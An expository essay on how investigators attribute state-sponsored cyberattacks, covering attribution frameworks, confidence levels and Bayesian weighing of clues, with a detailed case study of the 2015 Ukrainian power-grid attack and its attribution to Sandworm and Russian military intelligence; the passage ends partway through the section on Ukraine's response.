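# Attributing state-sponsored cyberattacks, from the 2015 Ukrainian grid attack to AI-enabled operations

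## What attributing a cyberattack involves

Attribution in cybersecurity means establishing who carried out a cyber operation and which state, if any, was behind it. Governments want to know this before they prosecute, impose sanctions or retaliate. It also helps defenders, because attackers tend to behave in similar ways from one network to the next.

For most of the field's history, attribution has started with evidence from the victim. In early 2016, investigators of the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid worked from damaged computers, the malicious programs they could recover from them and the surviving logs. An AI company in 2026 that catches someone using its model to break into networks starts with its own records of the attacker's sessions: the account, the payment, the instructions the user typed and the steps the model took. It may see only part of what happened on the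 victims' machines. The vocabulary of attribution and most of its rules of thumb come from investigations that started with the victim, and it is an open question how well they apply to those that start with the attacker.

### Machine, person, group, state

"Who did it?" can mean which machine, which person, which group or which state, and people often switch between these meanings without noticing. Lin's 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, uses an invented case to separate them. An attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas owned by Karen, who is 84. George, working from a computer in Greece, had taken over Karen's machine. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose leader, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service, the FSB. Over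 dinner two weeks earlier, Ivan had complained to Sergey about activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, but they did not discuss hacking.

Investigators who trace the attack only as far as Arkansas will find a machine and suspect the wrong person. If they trace it to Greece, they still cannot be sure that George was typing, since someone may have stolen his login. If they prove it was George, they don't yet know whether he acted alone or for the gang, or whether Sergey took Ivan's complaint as a request. Even if they establish all of these facts, one could make a case against Greece (where the attack started), China (George's nationality) or Russia (Ivan). Lin argues that more forensic work cannot settle that choice, because it depends on what kind of tie makes a state responsible, which is a matter of law and policy.

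Lin writes that attribution can identify the machine, the human intruder or the "ultimately responsible party". Groups should be a separate category, because analysts of state hacking often conclude that one group carried out a set of intrusions without ever learning any member's name.

Technical attribution links an intrusion to a known group or person from forensic and intelligence evidence. Political attribution is a government's decision to hold a state responsible. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, describe the technical work as the evidence on which the other judgements usually rest, and political attribution as a declaration that often draws on intelligence or geopolitical assessment and meets no formal legal standard. (International law has its own test of state responsibility, separate from both.)

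A government that has decided who was responsible for an attack may not say so publicly. Rupp and Paulus (2023) point out in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* that states can make the accusation privately, by summoning an ambassador or expelling diplomats, and that they may lose a source of intelligence by going public. Canada's published legal position, reproduced by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, is that states are not obliged to give the basis for an attribution. One official's remark also does not commit a government. After the 2015 grid attack, the US Deputy Secretary of Energy blamed Russia, while other US bodies commented that the evidence was not airtight. The lack of an official accusation is therefore weak evidence that a government doesn't know who did it.

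### Rid and Buchanan's layers

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) is still the most useful general account of how investigators get from a log file to an accusation. It treats attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, followed by the task of communication. Rid and Buchanan were arguing against a view, common at the time, that attribution was a technical puzzle investigators either solved or failed to solve.

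At the tactical level, analysts study how the attackers got in, the malicious code they used and the servers that controlled it. At the operational level, they combine these technical findings with other information and compare competing explanations to work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the standard example. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant and probably a set of the same centrifuges to test on, and very few organisations could have had both. At the strategic level, analysts ask who is responsible and why. The evidence for this is often ambiguous, and further code analysis cannot resolve the ambiguity. Rid and Buchanan remark that a minor power outage might be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance.

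Investigators do not work through these levels in a fixed order. A tip from a spy or a political crisis can start an inquiry at the top level, and analysts then look for technical traces. Certainty still tends to be lower at the higher levels, because forensic artefacts can show how the attackers got in but only hint at their motive. Even a large amount of technical detail therefore doesn't make the answers to strategic questions certain. This is particularly relevant to an AI company, whose session records may be extraordinarily detailed and still contain nothing about who gave the orders.

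A wider range of sources, which intelligence officers call aperture, helps at the upper levels of attribution. In 1998 US investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA, universities and other targets. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. A military task force then added intercepted communications, human sources and even old overhead imagery of suspect buildings, which it used to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. The investigators could attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they had this material.

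A single person can also connect the levels. In 2014 a researcher at the US security firm CrowdStrike was following an intruder who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data led to a name, Chen Ping. An online photo album in that name had a folder called "office", and details in its pictures, including military hats, matched a building in Shanghai that was the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Each step from handle to person to building to state needed a different kind of evidence.

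Attribution includes communicating the findings, because this changes what others believe and what the attacker does next. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, mentioned an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, Iran's cyber ambitions. The press took this as an accusation, but Panetta had not quite made one and had offered no evidence. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five named Chinese officers and listed victims and dates, which in Rid and Buchanan's view did far more for its credibility. Publication can also end an operation. When the Russian firm Kaspersky exposed a Spanish-language espionage campaign in February 2014, the operators shut it down within an hour.

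Rid and Buchanan name three limits on the quality of an attribution: the investigators' skill and resources, the time they have, and the adversary's sophistication. Before these limits apply, the political stakes determine how much money, staff and political capital a government will put into finding the culprit, and the stakes rise with the damage done. An attack on a country's power grid gets a thorough inquiry, while the theft of a small firm's customer list may get none. This is what Rid and Buchanan mean by their much-quoted line that attribution "is what states make of it".

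The model is based mostly on published company reports, plus interviews and focus groups with practitioners. It therefore describes how competent people attribute attacks, but does not measure how often they are right. Nobody has a good figure for that, because attackers rarely confess.

### Indicators, habits and names

At the tactical level, investigators work with indicators of compromise (IOCs), which are traces of an intrusion that others can search for on their own systems. Some IOCs are single items such as an IP address, a domain name or an email address. Others have to be computed, usually as a file hash, a short string that stays the same as long as the file does. If the hash of a program on one network matches that of known malware from another, the two files are the same. Rid and Buchanan, following an earlier study, add behavioural IOCs, which are combinations of actions, such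 as a particular style of deceptive email to junior staff, followed by remote logins to other machines and the delivery of a particular program.

That third kind overlaps with an attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the habits analysts look for. An attacker can swap an IP address in minutes, but habits take longer to change. The attribution rules published in 2025 by Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, treat addresses and domains as short-lived and malware hashes and TTPs as generally more lasting. The rules also give little weight to anything common, such as a hacking tool that anyone can download, while an odd configuration or a recurring mistyped command may be a strong clue.

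Analysts use such traces to define threat groups, which are primarily judgements that certain intrusions belong together. Unit 42 does this in stages. Analysts can first group two or more related events, such as a phishing email to one bank and an infection at another with the same file hash, into an "activity cluster". The cluster gets a label such as CL-STA-0001, where STA marks a suspected state motive. The analysts must write down why they think the link is more than coincidence, but they don't need any idea of who is responsible. They may promote the cluster to a "temporary threat group" if they are confident that it is one actor, usually after at least six months of observation and a closer look at tools, infrastructure and victims. The wait is meant to stop them from mistaking unrelated, opportunistic break-ins for a campaign. The group gets a proper name last, which requires high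 confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources.

Different companies do this separately, on different data, so one group can have several names. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* (June 2025) gives the example of Midnight Blizzard, which other firms may call Cozy Bear, APT29 or UNC2452. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have since matched their lists, and CrowdStrike counted more than 80 adversaries that the two could reconcile, though both companies kept their own names. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) introduced another set of names, in which Sandworm, the group blamed for the 2015 grid attack, is called SANDWORM RELIC. That name replaces two older Google labels, APT44 and FROZENBARENTS.

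No two firms see the same set of intrusions, so one firm's group can rarely be matched exactly to another's, as Google concedes. One company's group may include operations that another assigns to a different group. When two reports blame "the same" group, a careful reader checks whether they mean the same set of intrusions.

### How sure is "high confidence"?

DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* treats attribution as a question of "how and to what degree", and analysts usually express the degree as a confidence level. The scale comes from US intelligence. According to Lin, high confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credibly sourced and plausible, but lacks the quality or corroboration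 needed for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources. Security firms have borrowed and adjusted the scale. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, for example, ties high confidence to consistent reporting from multiple sources and few gaps in the intelligence.

These levels describe how well supported a judgement is, while separate words such as "probably" and "likely" express its probability. For example, a US estimate that Lin quotes holds with *low* confidence that Iran had *probably* imported some weapons-usable material. Governments often omit confidence levels altogether. Rupp and Paulus collected 164 official public attributions from the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, and only a few stated any level of confidence or likelihood.

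A 2013 report by the US firm Mandiant is a good example of high-confidence attribution. It tied a group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant had traffic from blocks of Shanghai addresses, keyboards set to simplified Chinese, victims in industries that China had declared strategic, and a nearby military unit with the right mission and recruits. The report also let readers judge the likelihood of the alternative, that some other well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers might have been doing the same work for years "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

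### Adding up the evidence

The standard rule for how far a clue ought to shift a belief is Bayes' rule, and its odds form is the handiest:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before considering a new clue, that the suspect carried out the attack, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clue if the suspect did it, divided by its probability if someone else did.

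Suppose an analyst initially puts the odds that Group X carried out an intrusion at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. The malware contains an unusual encryption routine, which appears in 60 per cent of X's intrusions and 5 per cent of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12. Multiplying 1/4 by 12 gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If the routine had instead appeared in 50 per cent of everyone else's intrusions, the ratio would have been 1.2 and the probability would have risen only to 23 per cent. This is why Unit 42 prefers rare indicators. The initial odds matter too. If they had been 1 to 99, the rare routine would have raised the probability only to about 11 per cent.

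Investigators seldom have figures like 60 and 5 per cent. Rid and Buchanan are sceptical of putting numbers on such judgements and warn that abstraction can hide a lack of insight. They are probably right that nobody should publish an attribution to two decimal places. The formula is still useful as a check on reasoning, because analysts who use it have to consider how often the clue would turn up if somebody else were guilty.

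An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of several clues only if the clues are independent, meaning that, given who carried out the attack, finding one clue doesn't change the probability of finding another. Suppose three security firms each publish a report blaming Group X, and all three rely on that encryption routine in the same malware sample. Treating the reports as three separate clues wrongly gives 1/4 × 12 × 12 × 12, which is 432 to 1, or 99.8 per cent. But once the first firm has found the routine, the other two will find it whoever wrote the code, so their reports have a likelihood ratio of about 1. The odds stay at 3 to 1, although the extra reports give some protection against the first firm having misread the file.

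Lin uses radar to illustrate the value of independent sources. If several radars operating independently each pick up a faint target in the same place, it is very unlikely that all of them are wrong. A second screen fed by the same radar adds no further evidence. Unit 42 applies this idea by giving information its top credibility grade only if other independent sources confirm it. Its analysts also try to trace a news story back to the original technical report before counting it.

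In most real cases, the clues are only partly independent, so analysts have to set the ratio for each new clue in light of the clues they already have. For example, Russian-language settings and activity during Moscow office hours are both easy to fake, and an impostor who fakes one will probably fake the other, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent clues would be. An AI company's records pose the same problem. The name on an account, the card that pays for it and its history of use may all point to one person, but if an intruder has stolen the account, they all point to the wrong person.

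## The 2015 grid attack and how it was linked to Sandworm

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a blackout. Fifteen days later iSIGHT Partners, a US threat intelligence firm, blamed a group it had named Sandworm. Few analysts now dispute the attribution, but the public evidence for it in January 2016 was fairly thin, and some of the best evidence came from later attacks.

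Two American documents from 2016 give the fullest account of the attack. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* is a public alert from ICS-CERT, the US Department of Homeland Security's team for industrial control systems. US officials had travelled to Ukraine and interviewed staff at six organisations, but they could not independently review the technical evidence. Three specialists from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, wrote *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* with E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing threat information. SANS had malware samples and had seen some technical data privately, but its specialists also relied on ICS-CERT's interviews, so the two accounts are only partly independent.

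### From the first email to the blackout

The attackers started with email. In February 2015 they sent some of their targets messages that contained no malware, only a link to an image on a remote server, with a different file name for each recipient. If the recipient's email program loaded the image, the attackers learned that this person had opened the message. Cherepanov and Lipovsky (2016), in *BlackEnergy*, suggest that the attackers were measuring how many people would read such emails and open the attachments. (Both work for ESET, a Slovak security company that had followed the group for years.)

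The attackers then began emailing malicious Office files to employees in about March. An employee who opened one saw a prompt to enable macros, which are small programs embedded in a document. Enabling them installed BlackEnergy 3, which gave the attackers remote access to the computer. The attackers didn't need to exploit a software flaw at this stage, because macros are an ordinary feature of Word and Excel.

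BlackEnergy 3 connected to servers that the attackers controlled and could load extra modules, including a password stealer and a keylogger. E-ISAC thinks that the attackers soon moved away from these first footholds and used stolen passwords to pass as legitimate users. They could then use the companies' virtual private networks (VPNs), which gave staff remote access and apparently required only a username and password, to enter the networks that controlled the substations. By the time of the blackout, they had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. At one company, they created new accounts and gave them extra privileges. ICS-CERT told industry in an update on 7 March 2016 that monitoring for this would have given weeks of warning.

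The attackers also had to learn to operate the grid. Each of the three companies used a different distribution management system, with its own screens and commands. The attackers wrote malicious firmware for the converters that pass commands from the control network to equipment in the substations. E-ISAC judged with high confidence that they tested their tools before the attack, probably on their own equipment.

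The blackout began at about 3.30 p.m., and the attackers hit all three companies within 30 minutes of each other. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) names the companies as Prykarpattyaoblenergo, Kyivoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo. In most cases the attackers took over a dispatcher's workstation through remote-access software that the company had installed, and opened the circuit breakers from there. The dispatchers could still watch the cursor move across the screen, but their keyboards and mice stopped working. The attackers opened other breakers by running the control software remotely and sending commands to the company's server through the VPN.

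The attackers had also prepared to slow the recovery. They changed passwords on important systems and corrupted the firmware of the substation converters so badly that even the manufacturer could not restore it. Towards the end they ran KillDisk, a program that erases selected files and damages the part of the disk that a computer needs to start. At one company, half an hour before opening the first breaker, they had scheduled the backup power supply to shut down the main data centre several hours later. KillDisk took full effect on computers that lost power this way and restarted.

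Meanwhile, thousands of phone calls swamped at least one company's call centre, so customers could not report outages. At first this looked like an attempt to hide the extent of the blackout from the operators, but E-ISAC later thought the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers.

Crews restored power by going to the substations, switching them from automatic to manual and closing the breakers by hand. ICS-CERT credited the speed of the recovery to the companies' experience with manual operation, and warned that US utilities rely more on automation. The Ukrainian companies could not trust their control networks for months afterwards.

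### Why the number of customers rose from 80,000 to 225,000

Kyivoblenergo, one of the three power companies attacked, told its customers that an intruder had disconnected seven large substations and 23 smaller ones, leaving 80,000 customers without power. When SANS published *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* in January 2016, Kyivoblenergo's figure was the only total available, and the order in which the attackers had hit the companies was still unclear. US officials later interviewed staff from all three companies and arrived at a total of about 225,000 customers.

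The Moscow Times attributed the figure of 80,000 to Prykarpattyaoblenergo instead of Kyivoblenergo. An early ESET press release said that half of the homes in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, about 700,000 people, had lost electricity. That number is not directly comparable with the utilities' figures, which are for customers (households and businesses) rather than people.

Kyivoblenergo had power back for all its customers by 6.56 p.m., a little over three hours after the outage began. The three companies took between three and six hours to restore power. The number of substations affected is less certain. E-ISAC counted at least 27 but suspected this was too low, while ICS-CERT reported more than 50 in its update for industry. By either count, only a very small share of Ukraine's electricity consumers lost power.

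### What the attackers left behind

All three companies told ICS-CERT that they had found BlackEnergy on their networks. ESET (2016) examined BlackEnergy samples from 2015 and found short labels that the operators used to keep track of infections. The labels included "kiev_o", "2015en" and "2015telsmi". ESET speculated that "en" might stand for energy and that "smi" might be the Russian abbreviation for mass media. If these guesses are right, the same operators were targeting several Ukrainian sectors and probably knew Russian, though many people in Ukraine also know Russian.

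BlackEnergy could help identify who had broken into the office networks, but it offered little evidence of who had opened the breakers. Cherepanov and Lipovsky collected 20 of the encrypted files in which the malware stores its modules, including some from energy companies. They expected to find a module for attacking control systems but found only general spying tools, several of which apparently dated from 2013 and 2014. Such a module could still have existed, because the operators could delete modules remotely and five of the 20 files were empty.

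KillDisk was a better clue to the attack itself, because the attackers ran it at all three companies at the end of their operation to hinder recovery. It also connected the blackout to an earlier attack, in which destructive malware of the same family hit Ukrainian media companies around the time of the October 2015 local elections. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had linked that attack to BlackEnergy. The version used against media companies tried to destroy more than 4,000 types of file, while the one used against energy companies targeted only 35, could wait for a set time before acting and deleted Windows event logs. The energy version also looked for a program that may have belonged to industrial control software. These differences suggest that whoever adapted the tool for energy companies had access to its source code.

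The surviving logs mostly showed how the attackers worked. In one case they used Radmin, an ordinary remote-administration program that keeps a detailed log. The logged connections to the operator's computer matched the time of the outage, which supports the view that people, not malware, opened the breakers. But such a log records only the last computer in a chain of connections, and that computer may belong to another victim, as in Lin's example of Karen in Arkansas. Nobody recorded the network traffic during the attack, and the substation devices kept no logs.

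Investigators traced the flood of phone calls to Russia, according to Sobczak and Behr. This is limited evidence of Russian involvement, because the attackers could have hired someone in Russia from anywhere. Cherepanov and Lipovsky found a Russian-speaking seller on a criminal forum who offered to jam a phone line for 50 dollars a day.

The choice of target pointed towards Russia, which had annexed Crimea in 2014 and was backing separatists in eastern Ukraine. Crimea still depended on Ukraine's grid and had suffered blackouts that people blamed on Ukrainian saboteurs, so an attack on Ukrainian utilities could have been revenge. The date also fitted, because on 22 December, an annual holiday for electricity workers, Vladimir Putin had praised Russian engineers for keeping the lights on in Crimea. But Russian businessmen owned majority stakes in two of the three utilities, and one of these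 owners was reportedly an ally of Putin. Revenge could explain why the attackers acted in December, but it does less to explain why they had broken in that spring. E-ISAC could not tell whether they had planned a blackout from the start or thought of it once they had access.

The skill of the operation also narrowed the list of suspects. The attackers had learned three control systems, written firmware for specialised devices and coordinated several people across three companies. E-ISAC thought this consistent with a "highly structured and resourced actor", and most of the dozens of experts that Sobczak and Behr's team contacted believed a state-sponsored group was responsible. That makes a lone criminal unlikely, but governments other than Russia's could have assembled such a team. The individual techniques were also not especially exotic. Grooten (2016) remarked in *Malware likely cause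 of power cut in Ukraine* that the case showed an attack did not need to be as advanced as Stuxnet.

### iSIGHT's attribution of 7 January 2016

iSIGHT had been tracking Sandworm since before the blackout. In 2014 it caught the group using a previously unknown flaw in Windows against the Ukrainian government and at least one US organisation. It named the group after references to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels in its malware. As Security Affairs recounts, the group had left a server in Germany badly secured, and iSIGHT found Russian-language files on it. This was part of the reason for calling Sandworm Russian.

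When news of the blackout broke, iSIGHT said Sandworm was likely to blame if BlackEnergy turned out to be behind the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sandworm Team Could Be Behind Ukraine Power Grid Attack*. On 7 January, iSIGHT's director of espionage analysis, John Hultquist, dropped the condition and told Reuters, "We believe that Sandworm was responsible." He cited BlackEnergy 3, KillDisk and intelligence from "sensitive sources".

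iSIGHT explained some of its reasoning in a post that Security Affairs quoted at length. Its sources had given it a KillDisk sample, the same one that Robert M. Lee of SANS had made public. It believed that this KillDisk was related to the malware from the October elections, which Ukraine's response team had connected to BlackEnergy 3. Its own sources also indicated that BlackEnergy 3 had been on at least one of the power systems that KillDisk damaged. And it regarded BlackEnergy 3 as Sandworm's "calling card", a phrase that IBTimes UK's *Ukraine power outage* quotes from the same post. Together these points led from the blackout to KillDisk, from KillDisk to BlackEnergy 3, and from BlackEnergy 3 to Sandworm.

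iSIGHT said it could not confirm that KillDisk had caused the outage. It suggested, correctly as it turned out, that the attackers might have used KillDisk afterwards to hinder the recovery. Hultquist said that Sandworm was a Russian actor aligned with the interests of the state, but that iSIGHT did not know whether it was freelance. iSIGHT had therefore made a technical attribution to a threat group but had not attributed the attack to a government.

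### Who else had BlackEnergy?

BlackEnergy began as a criminal product. The original version, a kit for flooding websites with traffic, appeared in 2007 and sold on Russian underground forums. Its source code later leaked. A rewritten version in 2010 could load modules for different purposes, and gangs used it to send spam and steal banking credentials. Cherepanov and Lipovsky thought several groups probably still had the malware, because ordinary criminals were using it at the same time as the spies. Grooten made the same point two days before iSIGHT's announcement, and an article for the Atlantic Council cited experts who said anyone could easily buy such tools.

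This objection is weaker against BlackEnergy 3 than against the whole family. The Finnish security company F-Secure described the new version in its 2014 paper *BlackEnergy & Quedagh*. It had a simpler installer and a new configuration format, and it no longer needed the component that earlier versions planted deep inside Windows. F-Secure had seen it used only by a group with political targets, which it named Quedagh and other firms tracked as Sandworm. So the leak of the 2007 code does not show that criminals had the 2014 version. However, F-Secure could report only on the samples it had collected, and it suggested that spies might choose a criminal tool because so many people used it. A group with that plan would have little reason to object if others had the new version too.

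An example using Bayes' rule, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Suppose an analyst has considered the target, the timing and the skill of the attack and puts the odds that Sandworm did it at 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. If Sandworm did it, the analyst expects to find BlackEnergy 3 on the victims' networks 80 per cent of the time, since the group might have used something else. If another capable attacker did it, the chance of finding BlackEnergy 3 depends on how many such attackers have it. Suppose that those who have it use it in half of their operations.

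| Share of other capable attackers with BlackEnergy 3 | Chance of finding it if one of them did it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Sandworm did it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 2% | 80 / 2 = 40 | 93% |
| 20% | 10% | 80 / 10 = 8 | 73% |
| 80% | 40% | 80 / 40 = 2 | 40% |

In the top row, the malware is nearly conclusive evidence that Sandworm was responsible. In the bottom row, it raises the probability only from 25 to 40 per cent, so someone else was still more likely responsible. iSIGHT's description of the malware as a calling card assumes something like the top row, while those who stressed BlackEnergy's criminal past assumed something closer to the bottom one. F-Secure's findings favour the upper half of the table, but nobody outside the group could count how many copies of BlackEnergy 3 others had.

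Sandworm soon showed why the 80 per cent should not be 100. On 20 January 2016 Ukrainian energy companies received another wave of malicious emails, this time carrying a backdoor called Gcat. Anyone could download Gcat free from GitHub, so on its own it would have been almost useless for attribution. Cherepanov and Lipovsky still assigned the emails to the BlackEnergy group, because the group's earlier emails had come from the same mail server and used the same trick with a hidden image.

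### Was BlackEnergy part of the attack?

There was a separate dispute over whether BlackEnergy played any part in the blackout. In February 2016 ICS-CERT described its role as unknown. According to the March update for industry, investigators could draw no definitive link between the malware and the outage. ICS-CERT argued that if BlackEnergy had played a part, it was most likely in the preparation, and that any other remote-access program could have done the same job. Around the same time, the security company McAfee, which had contacted an affected organisation, published a post about the malware's role titled *A Case of Mistaken Identity?* (2016).

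Engineers had good reason to doubt that malware had cut the power. SANS explained that a distribution grid keeps supplying electricity even if its control computers fail, because a circuit loses power only when a breaker opens. Wiping the computers with KillDisk would have stopped operators from monitoring the grid, but it would not have caused a blackout. E-ISAC concluded that neither BlackEnergy 3 nor KillDisk contained what was needed to cause the outage. The attackers caused it by operating the control systems directly.

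E-ISAC and ICS-CERT were equally firm that BlackEnergy had not opened the breakers, but the malware could still be evidence of who carried out the attack. E-ISAC thought the attackers had used it to gain initial access and steal passwords. Cherepanov and Lipovsky said it was "definitely used" in preparing the attack. ICS-CERT said only that it might have been the way in.

The main difficulty is that Sandworm's malware might have been on the companies' networks even if someone else caused the blackout. The campaign had infected many Ukrainian organisations, most of which did not suffer a blackout. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that Sandworm had infected any given power company for its own purposes. Even on the assumptions in the top row of the table, the chance of finding BlackEnergy 3 after somebody else's attack would then be 30 per cent plus 2 per cent of the remaining 70, or 31.4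 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 40 to about 2.5, and the probability that Sandworm caused the blackout falls from 93 to about 46 per cent. These numbers are as invented as the others, but they show that even a tool used by only one group is weak evidence if that group has infected many organisations across the country.

Finding the malware at all three companies strengthens the link to Sandworm, because a different attacker would have had to pick three targets that Sandworm had already infected. The three finds are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, since a Sandworm campaign against the whole sector would tend to infect all three companies.

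KillDisk is more useful evidence because the attackers ran it at the end of the operation, so it was not left over from an unrelated intrusion. But its connection to Sandworm depended on the October attack on media companies, which investigators had tied to BlackEnergy. The two clues are therefore not independent, and an analyst can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. If the October link was wrong, KillDisk would show that the same people had attacked media and power companies, but not who they were.

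### The private sources

Outsiders could not check iSIGHT's "sensitive sources". They didn't know whether these were people at the utilities, Ukrainian officials or other security firms, or whether the sources had seen anything beyond the samples everyone else was studying. ESET, SANS and iSIGHT were looking at overlapping sets of malware in early January, so their reports were not three independent pieces of evidence.

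iSIGHT's sources had placed BlackEnergy 3 on at least one of the damaged power systems, and ICS-CERT supported this seven weeks later when it reported that all three companies had found BlackEnergy. That gives the sources some credibility, but it does not confirm their other information, and the public could not tell how much of iSIGHT's conclusion depended on it. iSIGHT wrote that it had made the link "principally" because of BlackEnergy 3, which suggests that the secret material was supplementary. On the public evidence alone, I would call the January judgement a sound working hypothesis with moderate support.

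### Why E-ISAC named nobody

E-ISAC's report came out ten weeks after iSIGHT's announcement and explicitly left attribution aside. It was meant to help power companies defend themselves, and it argued that they could learn how such an attacker works and what the attacker is capable of without knowing who was behind the attack. A name would add little to their defense. The report also warned that too much attention to BlackEnergy 3 would leave companies waiting for a list of file hashes to block. Nothing about the method was specific to Ukraine's grid, and the next attacker could open breakers in the same way with a different program.

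Lee, the report's lead author, was also cautious about the evidence. In January he had told the *Washington Post* that attribution "is difficult and requires time", and that analysts had not yet seen what caused the outage. SANS warned at about the same time that some of the malware samples in circulation came from the wider campaign and might have had no part in the blackout. By March E-ISAC was certain that a cyberattack had caused the outages, and gave that claim the top score of five on its credibility scale, but it was not certain who was responsible.

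ICS-CERT's alert did not name an attacker either, although its successor, CISA, updated it in 2021 to accuse Russia. Ukraine's security service had blamed Russia almost immediately. Cherepanov and Lipovsky, whose company had done as much as anyone to expose the malware, wrote that they could neither confirm nor deny Russian involvement and found it "somewhat disturbing" that people were presenting speculation as fact.

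### The code links of 2018

Later attacks strengthened the case for Sandworm. The group seemed to stop using BlackEnergy after the 2015 blackout. In the second half of 2016, ESET found a new set of tools in attacks on Ukraine's financial sector and named the attackers TeleBots. The attackers and their tools had enough in common with the BlackEnergy group that ESET thought it had evolved into TeleBots.

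In December 2016, a second cyberattack cut power in Ukraine, this time using Industroyer, malware that could send commands to electrical equipment by itself. In June 2017, NotPetya, which looked like ransomware, spread from Ukraine to large companies around the world. ESET connected NotPetya to TeleBots by tracing the start of the outbreak to companies that already had a TeleBots backdoor. The backdoor had reached them through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian financial program that the attackers had compromised. Many people assumed that Industroyer belonged to the same group because Ukraine's grid had been attacked twice in a year, but nobody had published concrete evidence.

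The missing evidence came in April 2018, when TeleBots tried to install a new backdoor at an organisation that had nothing to do with industrial equipment. ESET (2018) named the backdoor Exaramel and compared its code with the main Industroyer backdoor. The part that received and carried out commands was very similar in both, as was the code for six of Exaramel's seven commands. Both programs also saved command output to a report file in the same way. The attackers sorted their targets by security product, as they had with Industroyer, and disguised the backdoor as part of an antivirus program. The main difference was that Exaramel used XML, a standard text format, for its settings and communications, while Industroyer used a custom binary format.

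ESET attributed Exaramel to TeleBots because the attackers used it alongside CredRaptor, a password stealer that ESET had seen only that group use since 2016. It linked Exaramel to Industroyer because their code was similar. ESET thought it unlikely that another group had shared the code or planted it as a false flag. Two unrelated programmers might use the same encryption routine by coincidence, but they are unlikely to arrive at the same command loop, six commands and way of handling output.

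This evidence changed the assessment of the 2015 attack, even though none of it came from the 2015 victims, because it showed what the suspected group was able and willing to do. In January 2016, iSIGHT was accusing a group known mainly for espionage of an attack with no publicly known precedent. By late 2018, there was published evidence that the group's apparent successor had used purpose-built malware to cause another blackout in Ukraine a year after the 2015 attack.

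The effect can be large even on the most sceptical view of BlackEnergy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group that had already attacked a grid would have a 45 per cent chance of being linked to another such attack within three years, compared with 5 per cent for a group that had not. The likelihood ratio is 9. With starting odds of 1 to 3 and the ratio of 2 for BlackEnergy 3 from the bottom row of the table, the odds become 1/3 × 2 × 9, or 6 to 1. The link to another attack therefore raises the probability that Sandworm carried out the 2015 attack from 40 to about 86 per cent.

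This reasoning is weak where it assumes that TeleBots and the BlackEnergy group were the same people, or close to it. ESET's report on Exaramel cites earlier research for that connection rather than proving it again. If that connection were wrong, the evidence from Industroyer and NotPetya would mostly concern TeleBots and would do little to identify who attacked the grid in 2015. ESET had also made most of the links itself, so a mistake in how it defined the group could have carried over from one report to the next.

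Linking the attacks also risked circular reasoning. If analysts had attributed Industroyer to Sandworm only because they thought Sandworm had attacked the grid in 2015, they could not then have used Industroyer as further evidence about the 2015 attack. The Exaramel comparison avoids this problem because it relied on the code of two backdoors, not on who had caused the first blackout. MITRE's *2016 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers and their methods, now attributes the Industroyer operation to Sandworm.

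ESET used several names for the attackers and did not attribute any of the operations to a state. It does not usually investigate the people who write or use the malware. By 2018 it had published evidence connecting two blackouts and the NotPetya outbreak to one group, but it had not identified any of the group's members or the organisation they worked for.

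## How governments tied Sandworm to Russian military intelligence

Governments later said that Sandworm was Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In February 2020, more than four years after the blackout, Britain publicly blamed the unit for the 2015 grid attack. The European Union and a US grand jury made similar accusations within the next eight months. All three announced their conclusions but withheld most of the evidence.

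### Two answers from Kyiv

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) accused Russia within a week of the attack. In a statement carried by Ukrinform in *Russian hackers plan energy subversion in Ukraine*, the SBU said it had found malicious software in the networks of some regional power companies and had stopped an attempt by "Russian special services" to interfere with them. It also mentioned the flood of phone calls. The Washington Times (2015) had reported the accusation by 30 December.

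The SBU did not say which Russian agency it meant, and its statement gave no evidence connecting the software or the calls to Russia. Its account of the attack was also partly wrong. The attackers had opened the breakers themselves and then wiped computers at all three companies. But according to T&D World's *Ukraine investigating malware attack on grid*, an SBU spokeswoman said the malware had failed to work as intended and that the blackout would otherwise have been much longer.

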